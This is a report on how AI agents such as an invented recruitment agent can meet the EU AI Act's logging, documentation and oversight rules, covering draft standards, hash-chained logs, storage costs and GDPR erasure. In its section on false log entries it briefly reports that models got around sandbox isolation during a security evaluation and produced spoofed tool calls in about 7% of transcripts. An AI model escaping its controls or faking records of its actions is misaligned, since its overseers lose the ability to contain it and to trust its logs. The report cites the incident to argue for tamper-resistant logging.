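# Whether AI agents can meet logging, documentation and human-oversight rules at acceptable cost

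## What the rules ask for and who must meet them

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for artificial intelligence according to the risk each use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and requires detailed documentation, automatic logs and human oversight for a longer list of high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before companies were selling AI agents, which are software that can work through a long office task by itself. Some of the work that firms now want to give to agents is on the high-risk list. Whether they can do so within the rules at an acceptable cost depends first on what the rules require and who must meet them.

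### What makes a system an agent

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools with little human involvement between steps, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves the reader to decide what to do with it. A developer gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, such as a database search, a calendar or an email account. The model produces a function call, a structured request that ordinary software executes. The result goes back into the model, which produces the next call, and this repeats until the task ends. One instruction can set off dozens of actions, and a mistake in an early one can carry through to all the later ones without anyone reviewing the steps in between.

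The Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer for firms, distinguishes agents from other AI by their ability to act. An agent takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect it. The Commission concedes that the distinction is blurry, but it considers the Act's existing definitions broad enough to cover agents. The Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. An agent that books interviews or edits files easily fits this definition. The Act therefore neither exempts agents nor sets separate rules for them, though the Commission calls its thinking on them "only preliminary".

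### Which agents are high-risk

The full duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that already needs a safety check by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control.

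The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as closed. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical files. The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The system's autonomy does not affect its classification, and a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class merely by adding a person who approves its output.

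Take an imaginary recruitment agent that handles 10,000 job applications a month for a large employer. For each one it performs 12 actions:

- it opens the application, converts the CV to text, files the details in a database and checks any professional licence against the official register;
- it compares the candidate's experience with the job description, gives a score, writes its reasons, places the candidate in a ranking and recommends an interview or a rejection;
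- it looks up free times in the recruiter's calendar, emails the candidate and updates the record.

That makes 120,000 actions a month. The agent is clearly high-risk, since Annex III covers recruitment and selection, and the European Commission gives CV ranking as an example even where recruiters make the final decision. Several of the steps would be exempt on their own, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. The draft applies this exemption to interview scheduling, licence checks, acknowledgement emails and sorting CV details into a database.

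Two rules override the exemption. It never applies to a system that profiles people, which an agent does when it evaluates candidates from their personal data. Regulators are also to assess linked components as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, and the draft explicitly applies this principle to agents. The high-risk rules therefore cover the calendar lookup as well as the score. A provider could keep a scheduler outside those rules only if it were separable and fed nothing into the decision, which is difficult for a product whose appeal is that one model runs every step.

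A customer-service agent that answers questions, changes orders and issues refunds for an online shop is not on the list. Its duties are lighter. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that talk to people, so customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. The same agent would be on the list if it worked for a bank and also judged whether a caller qualifies for a mortgage, because Annex III covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness.

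A coding agent, which writes and tests software, is not on the list either. It would be on it if an employer used it to score the programmers working alongside it, because the employment entries include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

Vendors of general-purpose agents have less certainty. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if the vendor's materials present it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding those uses only in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests them. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) therefore advise companies, in the law-firm briefing *AI Act Update*, to review their existing sales and technical documents.

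If a vendor clearly and consistently excludes hiring from its agent's intended uses, responsibility can pass to its customers. An employer that sets up the agent to rank CVs anyway has changed its intended purpose, and under Article 25 of the Act the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's paperwork. This rule may matter more for agents than the list of high-risk uses, because the same agent can fix code and sort job applications without being rebuilt. The Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

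The classification guidelines are not final either. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May and then extended the consultation to 23 July. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, report that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest version. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Simon and colleagues still expect the guidelines to influence what national regulators enforce.

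### The duties one by one

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must write the technical documentation, a file that lets regulators check how the provider built, tested and controls the system. The European Commission's online text of *Article 11* also obliges the provider to keep the file up to date, and allows smaller firms to use a simplified form. The contents come under nine headings in the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*. For the recruitment agent they would include:

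- the intended purpose, the version, and how the agent interacts with outside software such as the licence register and the calendar;
- any models or tools bought from other companies, and how the provider integrated or modified them;
- the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- test methods and results, with dated and signed reports, covering accuracy for particular groups of people and possible discrimination;
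- the human oversight measures, the risk management system, and the plan for monitoring the agent after release;
- changes over the system's life, including those the provider planned in advance.

Much of this assumes that a provider can describe beforehand what its system will do. That is easier for a CV-scoring model, which runs the same calculation every time, than for an agent, which chooses its next step while it runs. Agents also usually use a model that another company trained, so parts of the file will depend on what that company is willing to disclose. The provider must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years after release (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

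The logging rule is much shorter. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or may have changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article lists what each log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying faces at a distance. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

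Other systems must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The article doesn't specify whether the recruitment agent must log all 12 actions or only the score and the recommendation. The cautious reading is that it must keep a full trace, meaning linked entries from the first instruction to the last action, because a faulty licence check at step four may be the only explanation for a rejection at step nine. A provider could still argue that the article requires less.

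Keeping the logs is a separate duty from producing them. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the organisation using the system, to keep whatever logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. With one entry per action, the recruitment agent would have 720,000 entries in storage at any time after its first six months. Who stores them depends on where the agent runs. If the provider hosts it, the provider will probably hold the logs, and the employer may have only what the provider passes on.

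Human oversight is the least mechanical of the duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". More autonomy therefore calls for more oversight. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

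- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. Only in remote biometric identification must people confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and normally two people must do so. The provider of a recruitment agent could in principle choose approval before each action, checks on a sample, alarms for unusual cases, or some mixture. The power to reverse what the agent does is harder to provide. A recruiter can correct a score in the database at any time, but cannot undo a rejection the agent has already emailed. For actions like that, oversight has to come before the action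 to be of much use.

### Who does what

The Act divides these duties between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The provider writes the documentation, builds in the logging and designs the means of oversight. It must also run a quality management system (written procedures for the whole firm), put the agent through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements before release) and register it.

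Deployers are responsible for day-to-day supervision. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell job applicants when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and must inform workers and their representatives before using one on staff.

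The employer's recruiters can stop or correct the agent only through the controls the provider built, and the provider learns how the agent behaves in real hiring mostly from what employers report or from the logs it can access. A company that builds an agent for its own hiring has both the provider's and the employer's duties, because putting a system into service for its own use under its own name makes it a provider.

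### When the duties apply, and what standards would add

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law-firm briefing, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as the recruitment agent, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A stand-alone system already on the market before its date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Suppliers update agents often, so this exemption may not last long.

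The main reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that turn a legal phrase such as "appropriate traceability" into something an engineer can build and an assessor can check. They are voluntary, but once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Without a standard, a firm must work out its own solution and, under Annex IV, describe it in detail in the technical documentation.

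In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026. The others, including those for logging and oversight, were still in development.

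Outside the EU, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that firms limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, make specific people accountable, and require human approval at significant steps. South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years ahead of the EU's high-risk rules. Like the EU law, it has no separate rules for agents. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, to manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep documents. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

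### Three meanings of acceptable cost

None of the articles above caps the cost of compliance. Article 14 includes the qualifier "appropriate and proportionate", and the quality management rules take account of a firm's size, but a provider can't skip the duties because they are too expensive. Firms and legislators therefore have to judge whether a cost is acceptable, and people who argue about this often mean different things.

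Compliance cost is usually measured as a share of the product's budget. If documentation, logging and oversight together cost €100,000 (an invented figure) and the provider spends €2 million on building and running the agent, compliance takes 5% of the budget. Most companies would treat that as an ordinary business expense.

For a small start-up with €400,000 in yearly revenue, the same €100,000 would be a quarter of revenue. Having fewer customers hardly lowers the cost, because the technical documentation has the same nine headings whether an agent has three clients or three thousand. The Act's relief for smaller firms simplifies some of this work but does not remove it.

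The burden particular to agents is lost speed, which may never show up in a compliance budget. Spread over a month of 21 eight-hour working days, the recruitment agent's 120,000 actions come to about 12 a minute. If a recruiter has to approve each one, the agent can go no faster than the recruiter can read, and the employer pays for both. Checking only the final recommendation on each application reduces the approvals to about one a minute, but leaves the log as the only check on the other 11 actions per application.

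## Recording an agent's actions under the draft European logging standards

Two linked draft standards would be more definite than Article 12 about how many of the recruitment agent's 12 actions engineers should log. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging under the AI Act. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging in AI systems generally and comes from a joint committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC.

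### Two drafts, neither finished

The division of labour follows the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical content. The European text refers to it and adds an annex that links its clauses to the Act, which makes a presumption of compliance possible.

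A provider will need both the European draft and ISO/IEC 24970. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the official sample of the draft, lists ISO/IEC 24970 and the standards on risk management and quality management among the documents whose content forms part of its requirements. Logging thus depends on four documents, and only the one on quality management is finished.

CEN opened the European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. The international draft is further along; Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development. Neither appears to have been published by early December.

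After a standard is published, the EU must still cite it in its Official Journal. This took about three months for the quality management standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates that standard's adoption to 12 July and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October. At the same pace, the logging standard would give firms a presumption of compliance from about September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin. That is very little time to rebuild a logging system, so providers will probably have to work from the drafts.

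CEN and CENELEC can save time by skipping the formal vote if the comment stage ends positively, an exceptional measure described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave any comments for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

### Which events to log

CEN's European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Covering missing changes is useful for agents. For example, if the employer's procedure gives a recruiter one day to review a rejection and nobody opens it, the missed review counts as an event. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that the draft covers changes both inside the system, such as its performance or data, and outside it, such as its users or environment.

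The draft groups events by the purpose of recording them, and sets requirements for how a provider chooses them. For the recruitment agent, plausible candidates would be:

- for analysing hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to possible harm: the licence register stops responding, or a CV arrives in a language that nobody tested;
- for spotting a possible substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose: a new model version starts answering, or the employer begins to use the agent for promotions;
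- for the provider's monitoring after sale: error rates, changes in the spread of scores, and how often recruiters reject the agent's advice;
- for the employer's own monitoring: a growing queue of unreviewed recommendations, or an email that failed to send.

The provider must also decide how much traceability the system needs by examining the hazardous situations it has identified, including whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The Act's six-month retention period may be too short for hiring, because a rejected applicant may learn of a discriminatory pattern a year later, when someone else already has the job.

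CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version of the international text that went out for comment last winter, groups log entries by what triggers them: ordinary operation, automated monitoring or human oversight. Triggers from ordinary operation include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Those from monitoring include signs of bias or of model drift (gradual change in the model's performance). The draft calls risk the "primary driver" of which events to detect and log.

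The drafts probably require most of the 12 actions to be logged. The international text lists exchanges between the AI system and its components, and the use of outside data, as possible sources of log information. It requires logging functions to link entries where that is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A licence check that can lead to someone losing a job easily meets that test, but filing a phone number in a database may not. The provider still has to make the judgement, but now has a method and must justify the result in the technical documentation.

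According to the introduction to the international draft, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This problem is worse with an agent that chooses its own steps, since it may call tools in an order that nobody foresaw. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. For agents, it may be safer to record every tool call from the start and drop the useless entries later.

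### One application, entry by entry

The international draft lists possible contents for a log entry: a timestamp, the component that produced the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself, and a severity level. Kainan and Hershman (2026), of the software company JFrog, give a more concrete format in *Agentic process evidence*. They designed it mainly for coding agents, but most of its fields suit other work.

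Suppose a nurse applies for a hospital job. The table shows what the recruitment agent's trace could contain for its fourth action, the licence check, together with the recruiter's later decision. All the values are invented.

| Field | Recorded value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Application 48213 | Links all entries for this applicant |
| Instruction | Screen for nurse post 311 against job description 7 | Fixes the task the agent had |
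| Model version | The model name requested, and the dated version that answered | Reveals a change of model |
| Tool call | Look up licence 4O71926, taken from entry 2 | Preserves the exact request and its origin |
| Result | No match found | Preserves what the agent had to work with |
| Timestamp | 14 March 2028, 09:26:07 UTC | Puts the entries in order |
| Human decision | Recruiter 17 opened the recommendation at 11:02 and changed "reject" to "interview" at 11:04 | Identifies who decided, and when |

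Here the software that converted the CV to text misread a zero in the licence number as the letter O. The register had no licence under that number, and five steps later the agent recommended rejection. A log with only the score and the recommendation would contain a low score and plausible reasons for it. With the full trace, a reviewer can follow the rejection back to the conversion error at step two.

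The model entry records both the model requested and the model actually used, because a provider may request a model by a general name that the company running it later points at a newer version. Kainan and Hershman's format has a separate field for each, but both fields are optional, as is the name of the human reviewer. A provider of a high-risk system would do better to make all three compulsory.

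Engineers can record most of the information in the table with OpenTelemetry, a free and widely used set of tools and conventions for recording what software does. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation and holds a start time, an end time, an identifier and, usually, the identifier of the span that called it. All the spans in a run share a trace identifier, which software passes along with each call so that records from the agent, the database and the calendar can be joined afterwards. The provider wraps the model and tool calls in a few lines of code, or installs a library that does so, and each span then includes details such as the model and tool names.

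The usual tracing settings suit debugging and need changing for logging under the draft standards. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and results unless the provider chooses to record it, partly because it may contain personal data. Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces, and the component that sends spans to storage can discard new ones when its queue is full. The international draft covers this last problem by requiring the technical documentation to specify how the system reacts to failures such as an overloaded log memory.

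Tracing the agent won't capture the recruiter's decision, which happens two hours after the agent has finished, often in a different program. The employer's hiring software has to write its own entry for the decision, with the same application number.

### Making tampering visible

A provider facing a discrimination claim has a motive to edit its logs. Chained hashes make such edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and practically any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a chained log, the hash of entry *k* covers both that entry and the hash before it:

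h(k) = H(entry k, h(k−1))

If someone changes "no match found" in entry 4, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 5, and so on to the end of the log. With the common SHA-256 method, each hash takes 32 bytes, so 120,000 hashes a month add less than 4 MB.

Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate every hash, or delete the last few entries and leave a chain that looks intact. To prevent this, the provider can regularly send the latest hash to someone else, such as the employer, or sign it with a key that the log's administrators do not hold. When a piece of work is complete, Kainan and Hershman's software produces a signed statement that identifies each session log by its location and hash.

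Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signer may have left out relevant facts or included false ones, and a signature does not stop anyone from deleting the file. To deal with deletion, they propose a later checkpoint that blocks any work without a verifiable record. For the recruitment agent, the email system could block a rejection unless a complete trace came with it. The design is sensible, but they describe only its components and do not report them in operation.

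False log entries are a concern with agents. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them during a security evaluation. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A provider should therefore record each call in the software that executes it, because the model's own account is weaker evidence. Hashing that account preserves it but doesn't make it more accurate.

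### Volume, price and slowdown

The recruitment agent takes 120,000 actions a month. At an assumed 20 KB per action, it produces 2.4 GB of logs a month, or 14.4 GB over six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The figure depends on saving only what is new at each step. A language model has no memory between calls, so the agent sends it the whole context every time: the instruction, the CV, and all the earlier calls and results. If each step adds *s* kilobytes and the log saves the whole context at every step, the first entry takes *s*, the second 2*s*, and the last *ns*. A run of *n* steps then takes

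s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n+1)/2

For 12 steps, one method uses 78 units of storage, while the other needs only 12. The table compares the two methods using Amazon's 2025 list prices in its main US region, which are $0.023 per gigabyte a month for standard storage and $0.50 per gigabyte to feed logs into its monitoring service.

| | Only the changes | Whole context at every step |
|---|---|---|
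| One application | 240 KB | 1.56 MB |
| One month | 2.4 GB | 15.6 GB |
| Six months | 14.4 GB | 93.6 GB |
| Monthly storage bill for six months of logs | $0.33 | $2.15 |
| Monthly bill for the monitoring service | $1.20 | $7.80 |

Even the wasteful method is affordable for the recruitment agent, because its runs are short. But a coding agent that takes 500 steps on one task would use 2.5 GB if it saved everything at each step, slightly more than the recruitment agent's economical log uses in a month. Saving only the changes would take 10 MB.

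The most compact method stores the instruction once. Each later entry contains only the new material and a pointer to the previous entry, and an investigator can rebuild the context at any step by replaying the entries in order. However, many agents shorten their context during long runs by replacing older material with a summary. The log has to record each replacement as a separate change, or the replay will produce a context that the model never received.

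Monitoring services that specialise in agents often charge by the trace. At an assumed half a cent per trace, 10,000 applications a month would cost $50. Keeping logs for longer would add little, as three years of logs would take up 86.4 GB and cost about $2 a month to store. These sums are too small to decide whether a firm can afford a recruitment agent. At Amazon's prices, a year of storage and monitoring costs less than $20, well under the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. Choosing which events to log, justifying the choice and connecting the employer's software will take many such hours.

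Logging also takes computing time and, according to the international draft, can reduce performance. The best-known measurements are Google's, published in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman et al., 2010). When Google's tracing system traced every request on a web search cluster, the average response time rose by 16.3% and the number of requests handled fell by about 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 reduced the delay to about 2%, which was within the measurement error.

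Logging only a sample of actions would defeat the purpose here, but the 16% figure is a poor guide to the slowdown for agents. A web search finishes in a fraction of a second and involves many machines, so small delays add up to a noticeable share of the total time. An agent's step usually includes a model call that lasts seconds. If a step takes three seconds and writing its log entry takes five milliseconds (both assumptions), the slowdown is about 0.2%. The provider could reduce this further by writing entries in the background, but a crash could then lose the most recent ones. A rejection email cannot be recalled once sent, so it makes sense to store its log entry first.

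### What passes between the recruiter and the agent

Cheap and complete technical logs may still miss what went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures happen between people and the system. It calls such logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI share, and it proposes a minimum set of further entries:

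- transfers of authority between people and the system;
- the system's declared role compared with the role it actually plays;
- the points at which someone exercised oversight;
- repair, meaning attempts to correct a misunderstanding or a mistake;
- grounding, meaning signs that the person and the system share an understanding of the task;
- who owned the final decision.

In the nurse's case, the trace shows that a recruiter changed the recommendation after two minutes, but not whether the recruiter had noticed the licence error or simply liked the CV. If the wrong licence number stays in the database, the nurse's next application may fail in the same way. The agent's role is just as hard to determine from a single trace. If recruiters accept 99% of its rejections within a few seconds, the agent is in effect making the decisions, even if the employer describes it as an assistant.

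The paper supports its case with an artificial hiring workflow and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. These examples illustrate the gap, but they do not show how often ordinary logs fail or whether the extra entries would have prevented the harm.

The drafts also partly close the gap. The international text includes human oversight among its triggers, gives a user's override as an example of an event, and defines the transfer of control from one person or system to another. A provider could record most of the proposed entries under those headings. Signs of shared understanding are the exception, because software can record that someone opened a page but not whether they understood it.

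### Whether a log can support a legal finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes a more formal objection: a record can satisfy the duty to log and still be unable to answer the question a regulator or court needs to settle. The argument concerns yes-or-no findings about particular events. To support one, Janssen argues, a record must label the events in legally relevant terms and must contain the relation between them on which the answer depends. Janssen compares this with a bare log, which records only that an action happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. Four questions show what is missing:

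- Did protected data leave the organisation? A bare log shows that the agent sent something. It does not identify the content as protected or the recipient as an outsider.
- Could a person have intervened? The log contains the time of the action, but not whether anyone had the authority to stop it or enough time to do so.
- Was the agent's delegated authority valid? The log records that the agent used its access. It does not record whether someone had withdrawn that access, or whether it covered this use.
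- Did an information barrier hold? Janssen imagines one agent that may read confidential deal documents and another that may message a trading desk. Every action has permission, and the log cannot reveal whether information from the documents reached the desk.

The argument appears sound and is close to true by definition, since a log alone cannot answer a question that depends on a fact it does not contain. It is unclear how many real logs lack such facts. The nurse's trace already records one of Janssen's relations, because it shows which entry the licence number came from. Investigators can also combine a log with access records, contracts and the technical documentation. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if logs in use already contain the necessary information, and proposes an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions from a bare log,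 a log that also shows where information came from, and a log that has legal labels as well. The July 2026 version of the paper reports no results.

The criterion leaves out fairness and discrimination, the most important question in recruitment. Janssen excludes them because they concern patterns over many decisions and cannot be settled from a few events. Better labels on a single trace would do little to show whether the agent disadvantages older nurses. That requires the outcomes for thousands of applicants and some information about their ages, which privacy law may restrict.

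Both arguments face the objection that Article 12 specifies the purposes of a hiring log but not its fields. Legislators could have prescribed the fields, as EU rules do for records of trading orders, but chose not to. A missing "transfer of authority" entry is therefore not a breach in itself. Janssen concedes this and relies more on Article 14, arguing that a provider cannot demonstrate effective oversight with a record that can't show anyone was able to intervene. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that the logging duty itself requires more, but no court can have tested that interpretation because the duties don't yet apply.

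This reply is right about the law, but it gives providers less freedom than it first appears to, because the purposes of logging are binding. One of them is to help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous. If the most likely danger is that recruiters approve rejections without reading them, a log that omits how long they spent on each rejection serves that purpose badly, even if it records every tool call.

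The European draft leaves open whether a provider must keep evidence about the recruiters. In the context of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could meet that definition with evidence about the software alone. A separate draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, might cover the recruiters, but Portail Qualité listed that as under development too.

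A cautious provider would add a few fields to the log now: who was entitled to overrule the agent, when that person opened the recommendation, what they changed and why, and how long they had before the email went out. At an assumed 1 KB per application, these fields would add 10 MB a month. However, most of the information comes from the employer's staff and software, so the provider can get it only if the employer agrees to record it.

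## Spain's guidance on agents and the limits privacy law sets on logs

Extra log fields about recruiters would be personal data, as is most of the rest of the trace. The record of one job application contains a name, a work history, a licence number and an opinion of the candidate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act's logging duty gives organisations a reason to record and keep more, because nobody knows in advance which detail will explain a wrong decision.

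*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), covers both traceability and privacy. For traceability, it recommends logging the information each reasoning process handles, the sources the agent consults and the services it uses. It also recommends saving the model's random settings so that a decision can be repeated. For privacy, it recommends logging only "the essential information for an adequate level of traceability and security" and deleting it on schedule. The guide leaves each organisation to decide how to balance the two aims, according to the purpose and the risk.

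### Who answers for an agent's data

The GDPR divides responsibility differently from the AI Act. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing, like any other software, so the organisation that chose it remains the controller. For the recruitment agent, the controller is the employer, which cannot pass its responsibility to the recruiter who approves the agent's advice. The guide lists attempts to do so among the threats that agents pose.

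The role of each outside service depends on what it receives:

- a company that hosts the agent or its language model, and so receives CVs, is a processor and needs a contract with the employer;
- the licence register is a controller in its own right;
- a service that supplies only public information, such as opening hours, and can't link the query to a person has no role under the GDPR.

If the model company also trains its next model on the CVs, that training is a new purpose and needs its own legal basis. The employer has to map and document all these data flows.

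A provider under the AI Act will therefore often be only a processor under the GDPR. The employer is responsible for the personal data in a log it did not design. The provider probably becomes a controller too for any copy it keeps to meet its own duties under the AI Act, and the contract should specify which copy that is.

### Separating memory and logs

Agents hold personal data in two places. The first is working memory, which the agent uses to do its job. Short-term working memory lasts for one run, and long-term working memory carries facts and habits into later runs. The second is the logs, a form of memory that people use to manage the agent.

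The AEPD sorts working memory into information for the whole organisation, for one purpose, for one case and for one user. A firm could put everything in a single store and let the agent choose what to retrieve, or build a separate store for every user in every case. The guide accepts solutions in between, but treats separation between purposes as the minimum. Without it, if a hospital used one agent both to hire nurses and to manage sick leave, a former employee who reapplied could get a lower score because the agent retrieved an old sick note.

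Separation by user is meant to limit the effect of one person's preferences. If a recruiter prefers graduates of a particular university, the agent may store that preference and apply it to later rankings of candidates. The guide recommends keeping such preferences out of decisions that the organisation's policy should govern.

Logs can undo this separation, because when one language model serves several purposes, its log holds the prompts from all of them. The AEPD therefore advises a "no log" policy for shared components. The model's log would record only where a request came from and what type it was, while the hiring log would hold the content. The employer would keep its full trace in one copy under its own control.

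The guide tells organisations to set strict retention periods for each category of data in each component, but it doesn't specify a number of months. Organisations must tell people what the periods are or how they are determined. They must also design the system so that it can find, correct and erase a person's data in both memory and logs. This is harder when an agent has condensed many job applications into one summary, because deleting the original CVs leaves the summary in place. A provider could store the relevant application numbers with each summary, so that staff can find and rebuild it.

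Recruiters have privacy rights as well. A log of how long each recruiter spends on each rejection is useful evidence of oversight, and the AEPD accepts that traceability can be used to prevent abuse and bias by staff. But it also warns that such records can become "hyper-surveillance". To rank its recruiters by speed, an employer would need a separate justification.

### A rejected applicant asks for erasure

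Suppose that on 14 March 2028 the agent recommends rejecting another applicant for the nursing post, and a recruiter agrees. On 2 May the applicant asks the hospital to erase all their data. The hospital normally has one month to respond. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased when, for example, an organisation no longer needs it. It makes exceptions for data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to bring or defend legal claims. The exceptions cover only the data needed for those purposes, so the hospital has to check each item of the applicant's data.

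| Data | Ground for keeping it | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries that the AI Act requires | Legal obligation, Article 17(3)(b) | Keeps them until at least 14 September 2028 |
| CV, score, reasons and the recruiter's decision | Legal claims, Article 17(3)(e) | Keeps what it needs until the time limit for a discrimination claim has passed |
| Security records, such as who opened the file | Legitimate interest, Article 6(1)(f) | Keeps them briefly, if it can justify doing so against an objection |
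| The agent's long-term memory of the applicant | None | Erases it |
| Details saved for future vacancies | Consent, which the request withdraws | Erases them |
| Spare copies in the model company's logs | None | Tells the company to delete them |

The legal-obligation ground has a weak point, because the AI Act's six-month rule gives way to data protection law, while the GDPR in turn makes an exception for storage that other laws require. The most workable reading is that firms must keep the log for six months and the GDPR limits how much personal data goes into it, but a court could read the two laws differently. On this reading, a firm that saves the whole CV at each of the 12 steps will struggle to show that the AI Act required 12 copies, and it will also have to protect every copy and be able to find and erase it.

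Firms also cannot rely on the legal-obligation ground until the high-risk duties start in December 2027. A firm that logs an agent's hiring decisions before then needs another basis, usually legitimate interest or the defence of legal claims. The legal-obligation ground also does not cover the longer retention in the draft European logging standard, because that standard is voluntary. After September, the hospital would depend mainly on the legal-claims ground, which weakens once the time limit for a claim has passed.

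The applicant may not want the log erased, because if the agent discriminated, the log is probably the best evidence of it. Article 18 lets a person who needs data for a legal claim ask the organisation to keep it but restrict its use, instead of deleting it.

### Four ways to limit personal data in a log

The most drastic method is redaction at capture, in which software removes identifying details before it writes the log entry. The provider has to build a detector for each kind of detail, test it in every language the CVs use, and test it again when the formats change. If each trace contains 30 identifying details and the detector misses 1% of them (both assumptions), 10,000 applications a month would leave 3,000 details in the log. The details that the detector removes cannot be recovered. In the earlier example of the misread licence number, the error would not be visible in a log that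 contained only "licence number removed".

Pseudonyms lose less information because the log refers to the applicant by a code, and a separate key links codes to people. An investigator with the key can still recover the licence number and compare it with the CV. This requires running a secure store for the key and using the same codes in the provider's and the employer's systems. The data remains personal data while anyone can reverse the codes, and free text, such as a CV from the only male midwife in a small town, can identify people without naming them.

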